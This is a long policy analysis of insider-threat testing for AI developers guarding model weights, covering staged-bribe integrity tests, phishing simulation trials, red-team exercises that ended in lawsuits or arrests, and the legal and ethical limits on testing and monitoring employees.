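Moldova tried to give integrity tests a statutory basis with Law No. 325 of 23 December 2013 (Council of Europe, *Law on professional integrity testing*, 2014). Council of Europe staff commented on a draft in January 2013, and parliament changed the text before adopting it, according to a later Council of Europe paper on how to carry out the tests. The law and a set of related amendments took effect in February and August 2014.

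In June 2014 a group of Communists challenged the parts of Moldova's integrity testing law that covered courts. One Moldovan organisation defended the law, arguing that striking it down would hamper the fight against corruption throughout the public sector, as described in IPN's *NGO concerned that testing of integrity of judges can be declared unconstitutional*. It also pointed out that the Council of Europe had approved the bills.

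The Constitutional Court then asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, for an opinion. The commission was less supportive, finding that the law left room for interference with judges' independence and intrusion into their private lives, according to IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing*. It also found the testing body's mandate very broad, and wanted a clearer definition of it and criteria for evaluating how judges performed.

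The court ruled on 16 April 2015. Its president, Alexandru Tănase, said that the state has the right to test all public officials without exception, and that the problem was the method and the institution that carried out the tests. IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges* described the law as constitutional apart from some articles, while the *Newsletter* (2015) of the Moldovan legal organisation LRCM called the law unconstitutional in its headline. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Tarna said that rejecting the articles almost completely blocked testing, according to IPN's *CC decision on integrity testing will have relaxation impact, Sergiu Ostaf*. The state kept its right to test but could hardly use it until parliament repaired the law.

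Serbia's law had more basic gaps. Serbian authorities talked about integrity tests for four years before a 2016 police law introduced them. BCBP's *Police Integrity Testing* (2016), a critique of that law, complained that nobody had explained whether the tests would be random or only for officers under suspicion. The law was also unclear about who would be tested, whether the police had to notify them, what would follow a failure and how long the police could keep the recordings.

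A private company isn't bound by either country's constitution, but its staff will ask the same questions. The company should answer them in the written rules of engagement before testers make the first offer, including who outside the security team will check that the testers followed the rules.

### Whether it is right to tempt people

The strongest moral objection is that the test may cause the wrongdoing that people are then punished for. Suppose real recruiters approach one employee in 1,000 each year, at random. Someone who stays at the company for ten years then has about a 1% chance of receiving a real offer. Of every 100 such people who would fail a staged bribe, about 99 would otherwise have left without taking a bribe.

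Real recruiters look for debts, grievances and useful access, so an employee who would accept a bribe is probably more likely than average to be offered one. A single theft could also do enormous damage, for example if the stolen model helped somebody make a biological weapon. The people at risk have no say in whom the company trusts. Citizens who meet an armed police officer are in a similar position, which is a large part of the case for testing officers.

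Much of the difficulty comes from using the same test to protect and to punish. A company that wants to keep weights away from people who would sell them can move someone who fails to other work, without dismissing or prosecuting them. Reassignment is still a penalty, and colleagues may guess the reason. But it is easier to justify than dismissal or prosecution when the act had no victim, and it does less harm if the test was unfair. The company would also have to decide within hours whether to suspend the person's access. New York's disciplinary system was much slower. In the commission's sample, half the cases took about a year from charges to closure.

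Some tests are unacceptable however useful the results. A tester who posed as a recruiter and threatened an employee's family would cause real fear, and employees who gave in would have revealed nothing shameful about themselves. Staged offers aimed at people known to be in debt or ill are nearly as bad, because the company would be using its knowledge of their problems against them.

### Colleagues as testers

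Someone has to play the drunk driver or the recruiter in these tests. New York used its own police officers, some of whom had not volunteered for internal affairs. Under a 1994 order, the internal affairs bureau had first choice of officers who applied for investigative jobs, and it drafted the ones it chose for two years.

The commission interviewed about 40 former members of the bureau. Many had been unhappy about the draft because they feared being called "rats" and didn't want to investigate other officers. Most left with a very positive view of the work and said it hadn't damaged their long-term relationships in the department. They were still eager for the two years to end, partly because they earned less overtime. About 40 interviews can't establish how other officers felt about the former members, but they suggest that the job was better than many had feared.

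Police officers expect internal affairs to investigate them, but an engineer at a technology company doesn't expect a friend on the same team to be acting a part. If the friend offers a bribe and the engineer refuses, learning that the offer was a test may end the friendship. An outside tester can make the offer instead, since real recruiters are usually strangers at first. The company can then reserve its own staff for tests of systems, such as slowly copying marker files, where the tester is mainly trying to evade an alarm rather than deceive a person.

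Employees who take part should be volunteers who can withdraw without giving a reason. The control team should hold written proof that the company asked them to act as they did, because without it an honest report from a colleague could end their careers.

### Scoring only the report

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing only whether employees report an approach. A tester contacts an employee with a suspicious but deniable proposal, such as well-paid consulting for a client who wants to discuss how the company stores its models. The tester stops at the first reply, whatever it is. The control team records whether a report reaches the security team and how long it takes, but not whether the employee seemed interested. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests staged attacks of roughly this kind.

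Reporting rates are much easier to estimate than rates of bribe-taking, because reporting is more common. If 30 of 50 employees report the approach, the true reporting rate is probably between 46% and 72%.

Reporting is also a defence in itself. Suppose a recruiter has to approach five people before one accepts, and that each of the four who refuse has the same independent chance of reporting it. If the chance is 20%, the recruiter escapes all four reports with probability

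0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. At 60% the figure is 0.4^4, or under 3%. Raising the reporting rate would protect the weights without anyone having to identify the fifth employee. It helps much less against a service that has studied the staff and goes straight to the right person.

An employee might not report a staged proposal because it looked like ordinary spam, and the control team can't easily distinguish this from indifference or interest. Too many staged approaches would also overload the security team with reports about the company's own testers.

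How a company treats people who report concerns matters at least as much as how often it tests them. In one New York case, an officer anonymously reported overhearing a colleague mention past drug use. The bureau closed the case within weeks, but its reviewers reopened it and recommended surveillance of the colleague and an integrity test. They also recommended identifying the anonymous officer, and investigators then examined both officers' drug tests and personnel files. There may have been good reasons to investigate the reporting officer, such as checking whether the accusation was malicious, but an officer who heard about it would hesitate to report a colleague.

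## Fake phishing emails as tests of staff

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and record who falls for them, as RAND recommends at SL2. These tests have produced better measurements than any other way employers deceive their staff. Some companies run them every month on thousands of people, and the software that sends the emails logs every click and report. Researchers can also randomly assign staff to different treatments, which no police force appears to have tried with integrity tests.

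A fake phishing email imitates an attack by an outsider, with the employee as the intended victim. An employee who clicks on the link has made a mistake but hasn't betrayed anyone. A simulated insider exercise starts with the attacker already using an employee's account, as they would be after a successful phishing attack.

### Two large trials

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails that the medical centre UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The centre had randomly divided the staff into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked on a link saw a training page. In the fifth, the control group, they saw an error message that did not reveal the email was a test.

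The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. That is too large a difference to be chance, but it would hardly matter to a company with valuable secrets. Suppose 50 people can reach the model weights and each has a 10% chance of clicking on a given email, which was the median failure rate at the medical centre. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

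1 − 0.90^50 ≈ 99.5%

If training lowers each person's chance of clicking to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of 50 people clicks is still 98.7%, assuming they click independently. Engineers may be more careful than hospital staff, but even if each had only a 2% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one would click is 64%.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

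The choice of email affected results far more than the training did. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a new vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A security chief who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could therefore report a 29-point fall even if nobody had learned anything. The share of staff who had clicked on a link at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

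*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study from ETH Zurich, reports an experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff over 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email. The half assigned the training page took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, about 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the other half.

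One possible reason is that the training page made some staff feel safe. In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel this way, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed that the page had stopped a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them had seen the page, so this explanation is little more than a guess.

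The company also placed a warning above some of the fake emails. In groups of similar size, employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, those who saw a short warning 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed warning 1,289 times. The warnings thus prevented about two-thirds of the clicks, while the training page prevented none. The comparison is flawed because the company put these warnings only on its own tests, so attentive employees could have learned that a warning meant a test.

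These results also support giving testers an employee's password at the start of an insider exercise, which is a common practice. A quarter of the participants took at least one dangerous action in 15 months, so managers can't easily object to this practice. The argument is weaker at a company that uses hardware login keys, as Anthropic does.

### Why training might help, or harm

A second study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), investigated which part of the test changes behaviour. A company in Switzerland sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 staff. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others received a stern email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing.

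Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% with the training page and 1.5% with the stern email. These percentages represent only about ten people, one person and two people. The stern email taught nothing about phishing, yet it worked about as well as the training, and almost none of the employees interviewed afterwards had read the training material. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder. That could also explain the earlier result, since the emails in the 15-month trial came about two months apart, and a reminder may have worn off before the next email arrived.

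Others are less optimistic. Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated the experiment with 12,511 staff of a US financial technology firm and concluded, in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, that such training is ineffective. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but the click and the training page that followed it also seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

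Hydari and colleagues think that mistakes without consequences may embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged employees to report suspicious emails. The university hadn't assigned training at random, so these estimates depend on statistical corrections, unlike the results from San Diego and Zurich.

### Staff as an alarm

The most encouraging result of the 15-month trial was that the 21,000 employees given a button for reporting suspicious emails used it at a steady rate throughout. In the last five months they reported 918 real phishing emails, which led the company to 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 messages. About 68% of reports were accurate. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 a day.

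Lain and colleagues estimate that if attackers sent the same email to 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The second claim is a little generous. About a tenth of reports arrived that fast, so the chance of at least one within five minutes is

- 1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57% with 8 reports
- 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93% with 25 reports

At least 30% of reports had arrived within half an hour, so even if only 8 people eventually report the email, there is a 94% chance that at least one has done so by then. A mass attack is therefore detected within minutes.

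A recruiter approaches far fewer people than a mass email reaches, so fewer people could report the attempt. Participants reported about 9% of the fake emails. If staff reported recruiters at the same rate, an attacker who contacted five people would have a 39% chance of being reported at least once. The real rate for recruiters may be higher, because an offer of money for secrets is more memorable than an email about a parcel.

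Reporting rates also vary between employers. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart staff, of whom 16.8% reported the email and 7.2% clicked. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 5.6% reported and 12.5% clicked. The emails differed, so the figures don't show that Walmart's employees are more vigilant.

Feedback may encourage reporting. In the 15-month trial, employees who learned they had correctly identified a malicious email went on to report more than those who heard back only when they were wrong. But the researchers put anyone who had reported only harmless emails in the second group, whatever feedback they received, so the groups weren't strictly random. In the six-week study, boxes of chocolate for correct reports made no difference, and one employee said people don't need a reward for doing the right thing.

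### The holiday bonus and the Ebola case

On 14 December 2020, hundreds of employees of GoDaddy, a US company that registers internet addresses, received an email thanking them for a record year. The email offered a $650 holiday bonus, since the company couldn't hold its annual party, and asked them to fill in their details by 18 December, according to the Arizona news site The Copper Courier. Anyone who missed the deadline would lose the bonus, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy’s Email Phishing Simulation Debacle*.

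About 500 GoDaddy employees clicked on a company email that falsely offered a holiday bonus. Two days later GoDaddy told them they had failed a phishing test and would have to take security training, according to Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus* (2020). After the story became public, a spokesman told the news agency AFP that the company had apologised to employees who found the test insensitive. He said the email had imitated real attacks but that GoDaddy needed to "be more sensitive to our employees", according to the AFP report carried by NDTV.

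Criminals do use lures like the one in GoDaddy's test. But the sender's address ended in GoDaddy's own domain name, so it would have reassured employees who followed the usual advice to check it. An attacker who had taken over a company account could also have sent email from such an address. Still, staff must be able to trust some messages about their pay, and the test made the payroll department's job harder.

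The University of California, Santa Cruz made a similar mistake with a test that relied on fear. On 18 August 2024, its information security team sent staff an email with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". According to the local news site Lookout Santa Cruz, the email claimed that an employee had caught the virus on a trip to South Africa. The university's health centre had to announce the same day, in *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), that there were no cases on campus.

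On Monday the university's chief information security officer, Brian Hall, apologised for causing unnecessary panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages, and acknowledged that the email had spread harmful misinformation about South Africa. Hughey (2024), a university official, wrote in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the security team had based the test on a real incident and was reviewing its processes.

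Alicia Riley, a sociologist at the university who studies infectious disease, was one of the people most upset by the email. She believed it at first, then checked with colleagues, contacted a friend who had worked in Liberia during the Ebola outbreak and reported the email to the IT department. Hours later she received a cheerful reply congratulating her on spotting a simulation. The software counted her as a success, but the test had taken up part of a Sunday for her and several other people. A company that records only clicks and reports would not learn about that lost time.

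### Trust, stress and blame

Critics argue that such tests make employees see the security team as an enemy, and that employees blamed for mistakes stop reporting them. The British research centre CREST noted in 2020 that nobody had directly tested some of these claims.

The evidence since then is still thin. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a literature review, found that most employees felt shocked, surprised or angry with themselves when researchers revealed that an email had been a test. It warned that reprimands might damage trust and discourage reporting, but its evidence did not establish that they do. Although researchers had studied training pages since at least 2007, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues describe *Simulated Stress* (2024) as the first study to measure both employees' stress and their confidence in their ability to cope. Both affect how well people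 learn, so a test that frightens employees could undermine the learning it is meant to produce.

Interviews in the six-week study gave a more favourable picture. Most of the 25 employees approved of the tests, and some were relieved to have made their mistake with a harmless email. A minority were annoyed or objected to the extra work. But the company had run such tests for years, and people who agree to an interview may like the tests more than people who decline. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) likewise surveyed staff after a test at a small firm, with only 21 respondents. Most of what researchers know about employees' views comes from a small share of the people they could have asked:

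| Study | Asked or tested | Answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month trial | 1,000 | 151 | 15% |
| Lain and colleagues, six-week study | about 200 | 25 | about 13% |
| *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* | 93 | 21 | 23% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, Walmart | more than 50,000 | nearly 3,000 | under 6% |

Low response rates can hide a lot of resentment. Suppose 40% of staff resent the tests and are a third as likely to answer as the others. The share of resentful people among the respondents would be

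0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 3) ≈ 18%

or less than half the true figure.

Employees' behavior is better documented than their feelings, and it shows little sign that tests suppress reporting. Reports didn't decline over the 15-month trial. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on a test and seeing the training page made an employee 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next one. However, neither study included a group that received no tests.

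The programmes in these trials were also mild. At UC San Diego Health, managers promised that the results would not affect anyone's job. Nobody has run a trial in which half of the staff receive a fake bonus offer, so the evidence that such lures damage trust consists of two public apologies and the complaints that prompted them. This is weak evidence of how much damage the lures do, but managers can expect a false promise of money to anger people.

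### What an insider exercise can borrow

The first lesson is to tell staff that tests happen. CREST advises against secret phishing tests because they make people feel under surveillance. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew about the programme but not the dates, and more than half still failed at least once, so a general announcement doesn't spoil this kind of test. It is more likely to spoil a staged bribe, because someone considering a bribe has days to wonder who is really offering it, while people click on links because they are busy and not thinking about tests.

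Companies should also avoid punishing individuals for mistakes. According to CREST, punishment breeds distrust and can lead to legal challenges, and companies need people who will report attacks. The stern emails in the six-week study were a mild consequence, and they did reduce repeat clicks. In that group, 6.6% clicked on all three phishing emails, compared with 15% of the control group. But the training page was about as good at stopping people from giving away their details, and it didn't involve a manager. Compulsory training for people who failed twice produced no measurable improvement.

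In an insider exercise, the same leniency should apply to a colleague who lends a badge or approves a request without reading it, but not to someone who knowingly sells access. The company usually gains more by changing the system that allowed the mistake, just as a warning above an email prevented more clicks than a lesson afterwards.

The GoDaddy and Santa Cruz cases suggest that companies should avoid lures that promise pay or threaten health, jobs or family. Criminals will keep using these lures, and a company that doesn't test them won't know how its staff would respond, but it can still warn people about them openly. In the six-week study, Lain and colleagues suggest replacing some surprise tests with drills, in which an email identifies itself as an exercise and asks the reader to practise reporting it. They compare this to fire drills, which also began as surprises. A security team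 could use such a drill to show staff a fake bonus email without raising their hopes.

It also helps to consult whoever runs the real service that a fake email imitates. If a doctor from the health centre had been on Santa Cruz's control team, the Ebola email would probably never have gone out. The company in the 15-month trial had to cancel a test that imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it confused people there. An insider exercise with a fake request from an executive could cause the same confusion, so the control team needs someone who can quickly tell worried staff that the request isn't real.

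Companies should tell participants about the test afterwards. Neither of the two large trials included a general debriefing. In the six-week study, the company explained the experiment to participants by email and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data. Only 14 did. Some of the others may not have read the email, but the low number suggests that explaining a test honestly carries little risk for a company.

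### One target instead of thousands

When 56% of staff have failed a phishing test, a failure reveals little about any one of them, and the researchers in San Diego and Zurich never saw the names. An insider exercise, by contrast, may target a single person. If a company reports that one of its two administrators approved an unjustified copy of the marker file, leaving out the name protects neither of them, because colleagues have a 50% chance of guessing correctly and both administrators know who it was.

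Staff who fail an insider exercise also face a worse accusation. Clicking on a link suggests haste, whereas agreeing to meet a fake recruiter suggests disloyalty, even if the employee only wanted to find out more before reporting it. A phishing email also deceives its reader for seconds or minutes, while a slow copying exercise deceives the tester's colleagues for a year. The phishing studies measured nothing comparable, so a company planning such an exercise can't rely on their mostly favourable interviews for reassurance.

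Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Few AI developers have enough staff for two such groups. A company with 50 people near the weights can't run a useful trial of whether its insider exercises improve their behaviour, so it will have to judge each exercise by the specific weaknesses it reveals.

A test is also harder to keep secret in a small group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* describes a year of monthly phishing tests in which researchers split staff at random into 30 groups, partly to stop colleagues from warning one another. A team of 50 who work side by side can't be split that way. If one of them receives a strange offer and tells the others, the control team loses its remaining targets, but the employee has done what the company should want. The rules of engagement should count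 such a warning as a success and end that round of approaches.

Since one person bears most of the exposure, the debriefing has to be individual. Somebody other than the employee's manager should explain the exercise in private, on the day it ends, before the security team discusses the results. The employee should see what the testers recorded, be able to correct it, and know who else will read it and when the company will delete it. The company could also ask about trust in the organisation, fairness, stress and the feeling of being monitored, which *Simulated Phishing and Employee Cybersecurity Behaviour (SPEC)* (Blythe, Gray and colleagues, 2020) examined in an experiment on phishing tests. Too few people would be involved for statistics, but the control team could use the answers to decide whether to run the exercise again.

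## Authorized tests that ended in arrests or lawsuits

GoDaddy and the University of California, Santa Cruz apologised for phishing tests that upset their staff. Organisations that send testers into buildings, or let them use force, risk more serious consequences. A US Navy exercise in 1986 led to a lawsuit for more than $6 million, and two professional testers were jailed over a 2019 test of an Iowa courthouse. Someone in authority had approved each exercise, but there were disputes about what the approval covered and whose approval counted.

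### Red Cell and the hostage at Seal Beach

The US Navy set up Red Cell in 1984 because Vice Admiral James Lyons worried that its bases were complacent about terrorism. Richard Marcinko, a former commander of the counterterrorism unit SEAL Team Six, led the classified team of about a dozen men, nearly all from his old unit. In 1985 they planted dummy explosives at the Norfolk naval base and took its commander hostage. At the New London submarine base, they got dummy charges into a submarine's control room. At Point Mugu, where Air Force One was parked while President Reagan was on holiday, they left a stolen weapons carrier full of dummy bombs next to the plane. Much of the detail comes from Marcinko's memoir, *Rogue Warrior*, and he had good reason to make the raids sound impressive.

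In March 1986 the team spent 12 days testing the Seal Beach Naval Weapons Station in California. Ronald Sheridan, second-in-command of the base's civilian guards, later sued. His lawyer, Carl Pearlston, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Sues U.S., Says He Was Beaten, Kidnaped in Exercise* (1987) that the team got in several times, placed dummy explosives and occupied key areas. Pearlston said Sheridan had expected the exercise to stay on the base and the surrounding streets, without undue force. Sheridan said in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Weapons Base Guard, Wife Recall 30 Hours of Terror* (1987) that nobody had warned him he would be the hostage.

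At about 3:30 a.m. on 20 March, a man with a gun met Sheridan outside his home, showed a badge and told him this was part of the exercise. The team drove him to a motel in Costa Mesa and refused his requests to leave. In the afternoon the men learned by telephone that they had to stay overnight, which seemed to irritate them. A video crew arrived. Sheridan said the men handcuffed him, tied a pillowcase over his head, stripped, kicked and punched him, put his head in the toilet and dunked him in the bath. They continued for several minutes after he yelled that he might have a broken rib, and they refused to let him see a doctor. He spent a month on disability leave.

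His wife had watched the abduction while holding a loaded revolver and aimed it three times before deciding not to shoot. When she phoned the base, staff told her it was an exercise and not to call the police.

This account comes from the Sheridans and their lawyer. The Navy declined to comment while its legal department investigated. The two newspaper reports differ on some details, such as whether the captivity lasted 28 hours or more than 30. The men filmed what they did, so the investigators may have had better evidence than witnesses' memories.

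Kidnapping a security officer simulates the coercion of an insider. A hostage exercise could test, without violence, whether the base notices that an officer is missing, cancels his badge and refuses instructions he gives under threat. Pearlston said that the men asked no questions during the beating, so the beating didn't test whether a captive would give up secrets.

Pearlston reported the Navy's defence that the only limit on force had been to break no bones and draw no blood. Sheridan understood the limit to be "no undue physical force". The two sides could therefore agree that there was a limit but disagree about whether the team had kept to it.

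Navy officials also told Pearlston that they considered Sheridan a Navy employee. This mattered because federal employees hurt on duty normally receive workers' compensation and can't sue the government. California's system for private employers is similar, but it makes an exception for a wilful physical assault by the employer. An AI developer there whose testers hurt an employee therefore couldn't rely on workers' compensation to prevent a lawsuit.

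A few years later, in a case unrelated to Seal Beach, a federal jury convicted Marcinko of conspiring to defraud the government in a $113,000 kickback scheme on a hand grenade contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-SEAL Unit Head Convicted of Fraud*. He said the Navy had pursued him because his raids had embarrassed senior officers, which a Navy official denied. A Navy investigator attributed the crimes of SEAL Team Six members to the independence and arrogance created by the unit's extreme secrecy. Even in a secret exercise, someone outside the red team needs to be able to monitor the testers as they work.

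### Two testers in an Iowa jail

In 2019 Iowa's judicial branch hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. The two testers wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that their client had authorised physical tests at five locations. On 11 September they broke into the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm.

DeMercurio and Wynn showed their authorisation papers to the deputies who came, and six law enforcement officials told them that they were free to go, according to their lawyer's press release, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The county owned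 the building, which the state's courts used.

The client's position was also unclear. The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking if the testers did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a digest of news coverage. But after the arrests, the state's court administrators said they hadn't intended or expected the work to include forced entry. A tester can reasonably believe that picking a lock without damaging it isn't forced entry, but a court administrator who has never seen it done may disagree.

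The two men spent about 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanours and dropped them in early 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared Of All Criminal* (2020) blamed a miscommunication between local law enforcement and the judicial branch. Leonard still insisted that the testers had acted illegally.

De Mercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff, and on 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle for $600,000. The settlement left undecided whether the testers' work was authorised, although they wrote that it confirms this. Defendants often settle to avoid a trial. The payment is still a large sum for a county to pay over one night's arrests. Each tester's share was $300,000 before any legal costs, more than six years after the arrests.

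### Who can consent to a test

An AI developer is in a more complicated position than the Iowa courts, because it works on other companies' property. It may rent its offices, store its weights with a cloud provider and buy data from contractors whose staff work in their own buildings. The chief executive's signature covers only what the developer itself controls:

| What the tester touches | Who else must agree | What could go wrong without agreement |
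|---|---|---|
| Rented office | The landlord, who often runs the lobby and employs the guards | Guards call the police about a tester on a shared floor |
| Cloud account | The provider, for anything beyond the developer's own account | The tester probes the software that separates customers |
| Contractor's systems | The contractor | The tester logs in to a system that also holds other clients' data |
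| Employee's phone or home | That employee | The tester commits a crime that no employer could authorise |

Cloud providers publish rules for security testing by their customers. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers run test attacks on their own accounts, for a list of services, without asking first, but doesn't let them attack its underlying infrastructure. A developer can't test by itself whether a dishonest employee of the provider could copy its model weights. It would have to persuade the provider to join the exercise, and people at both companies would then know about it.

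Asking for permission can also threaten secrecy in smaller ways. For example, the landlord's manager may mention the request to the guards. The developer can reduce this risk by putting the permission into the lease or contract years in advance, so that nobody has to ask shortly before an exercise.

### Authorisation under computer crime law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money in an FBI sting to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the Act, ruling that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, and that using permitted parts with a bad motive doesn't count.

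In an insider exercise, therefore, an engineer who copies marker files that their job lets them open probably doesn't violate the Act, even without a letter. They need the company's written permission to use a colleague's password or open an administrator's folder. Deleting or damaging data is a separate offence, so if the tester will erase copies, as Linwei Ding did, the permission must cover that too.

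Trade secret law matters as well as the Act, because an employee can steal trade secrets with their own account, as Ding did. Using fictitious documents doesn't fully protect a tester, because a federal appeals court decided in *United States v. Hsu* (1998) that prosecutors may charge an attempt or a conspiracy to steal trade secrets even if the thief could never have got a real one. Proof that the owner asked for the theft does protect the tester, because it shows that they didn't intend to harm the owner.

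In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It wouldn't have helped De Mercurio and Wynn even if it had existed at the time, because Iowa charged them with burglary under state law.

### Recording staff in California and monitoring them in Europe

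New York's police department relied on hidden recordings to prove what happened in its integrity tests. A private company in California would usually break the law by doing the same. The state requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, and exempts police but not employers. Someone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater. If testers secretly recorded one call with each of 50 employees, the company could owe

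50 × $5,000 = $250,000

The tester can write notes immediately after the call instead. Notes are weaker evidence, but this matters little if the company only wants to know whether the employee reported the call.

Logs of what employees do on company systems are much safer, provided the company has told them about the monitoring. California's privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023 and generally lets them ask what personal information their employer holds about them. A company that records how each person responded to a staged approach should assume that the person may read the record.

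European law is stricter about secret monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for collecting personal data, and an employee's consent rarely counts because the employer has power over them. Before it starts monitoring, a company would probably have to assess the risks to employees in writing and show that its legitimate interest in protecting the model weights outweighs their interest in privacy.

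In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft. The court added that the slightest suspicion wouldn't be enough. A random integrity test starts with no suspicion, so it would be harder to defend than a targeted one. A slow copying exercise is easier to justify because the person the company watches most closely is a volunteer.

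In Germany, employees elect works councils, which have a right to agree or object to any technical system capable of monitoring staff. A developer with an office in Munich therefore can't deploy new monitoring software there for an exercise without telling the council. The practical solution is to negotiate a standing agreement that sets out permitted methods, who sees the results and when the company deletes them, but leaves out dates and scenarios. If the council wants more, one member could join the control team, under the same duty of secrecy as everyone else.

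### Controlled and classified material

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An outside red team with members from several countries could therefore break the law by opening a controlled design document, even if the developer's letter allowed it. Fictitious markers avoid this problem only if testers never have to open the real files stored around the markers. The control team should check whether the testers' citizenships allow them to see the material within reach before giving them any help with access.

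Only the government can authorise access to classified material, so a developer with defence contracts would have to leave its classified systems out of the exercise or get the responsible agency to approve and probably run it.

Companies with clearances must also report suspicious contacts to the government. Suppose a tester posing as a foreign consultant approaches an engineer who holds a clearance. The engineer tells the security team, which files the required report, and federal agents come to interview the consultant. Lying to them is a crime, so the tester has to stop pretending at once. The control team should intercept such a report before it leaves the company, or tell someone at the agency about the exercise beforehand.

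### Journalists, regulators and lawyers

A developer should forbid its red team from posing as journalists, regulators, or lawyers who represent whistleblowers. A red team might want to use these disguises because real spies may pose as journalists, and because a worried employee would speak more openly to a regulator or a whistleblower's lawyer than to a stranger offering money.

Some of these disguises are illegal. Pretending to be a federal official and acting as one is a crime, and the employer's consent is no defence because the law protects the government's authority, which the employer can't waive. A tester who falsely claims to be a practising lawyer breaks California law, and an employee who believes the claim may reveal what they think is legally privileged information.

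The stronger reason is the effect on people with genuine concerns. Besides imposing security duties, SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to California's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An insider exercise would target many of these employees, because people who work on security and safety often have the most sensitive access.

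The deterrence that makes staged bribes useful does harm here. Suppose officials contact two employees a year about a real investigation, while the company stages eight fake calls. An employee who gets a call would have an 80% chance of talking to a tester and should probably hang up. Suppose also that five employees know about a serious danger and that each would independently tell an official with a probability of 50%. The chance that the official hears about it is

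1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

If fear of a test cut each person's probability to 10%, the chance would fall to 41% without the company threatening or punishing anyone.

SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists, so posing as a reporter looks legally safer than posing as a regulator. But US labour law gives most non-managers the right to talk to the press about their working conditions, and forbids employers to spy on them when they do. Employees who have met a fake reporter will also be wary of real ones, who may be the only outsiders interested in a problem that regulators have ignored.

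Real attackers will use the disguises that the rules forbid in tests, so a company can teach staff to call back through a newspaper's or agency's published number, and practise this in an announced drill. In covert tests, the red team can still pose as recruiters, suppliers, consultants or fellow researchers, which are also the disguises that Nevo's patient recruiter would probably choose. Employees have no protected right to report to any of these people.

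An exercise can also pick up real reports by accident. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. A tester with an administrator's account could read them and perhaps work out who wrote them, so the exercise should exclude the channel. If an employee tells a tester about a genuine danger, the tester should end the conversation and pass the information to a lawyer outside the security team. California law bars employers from retaliating against someone because they believe that person might report a violation. A manager who learned from an exercise that an engineer was ready to go to the authorities, and later dismissed that engineer, would struggle to prove that the dismissal was unrelated.

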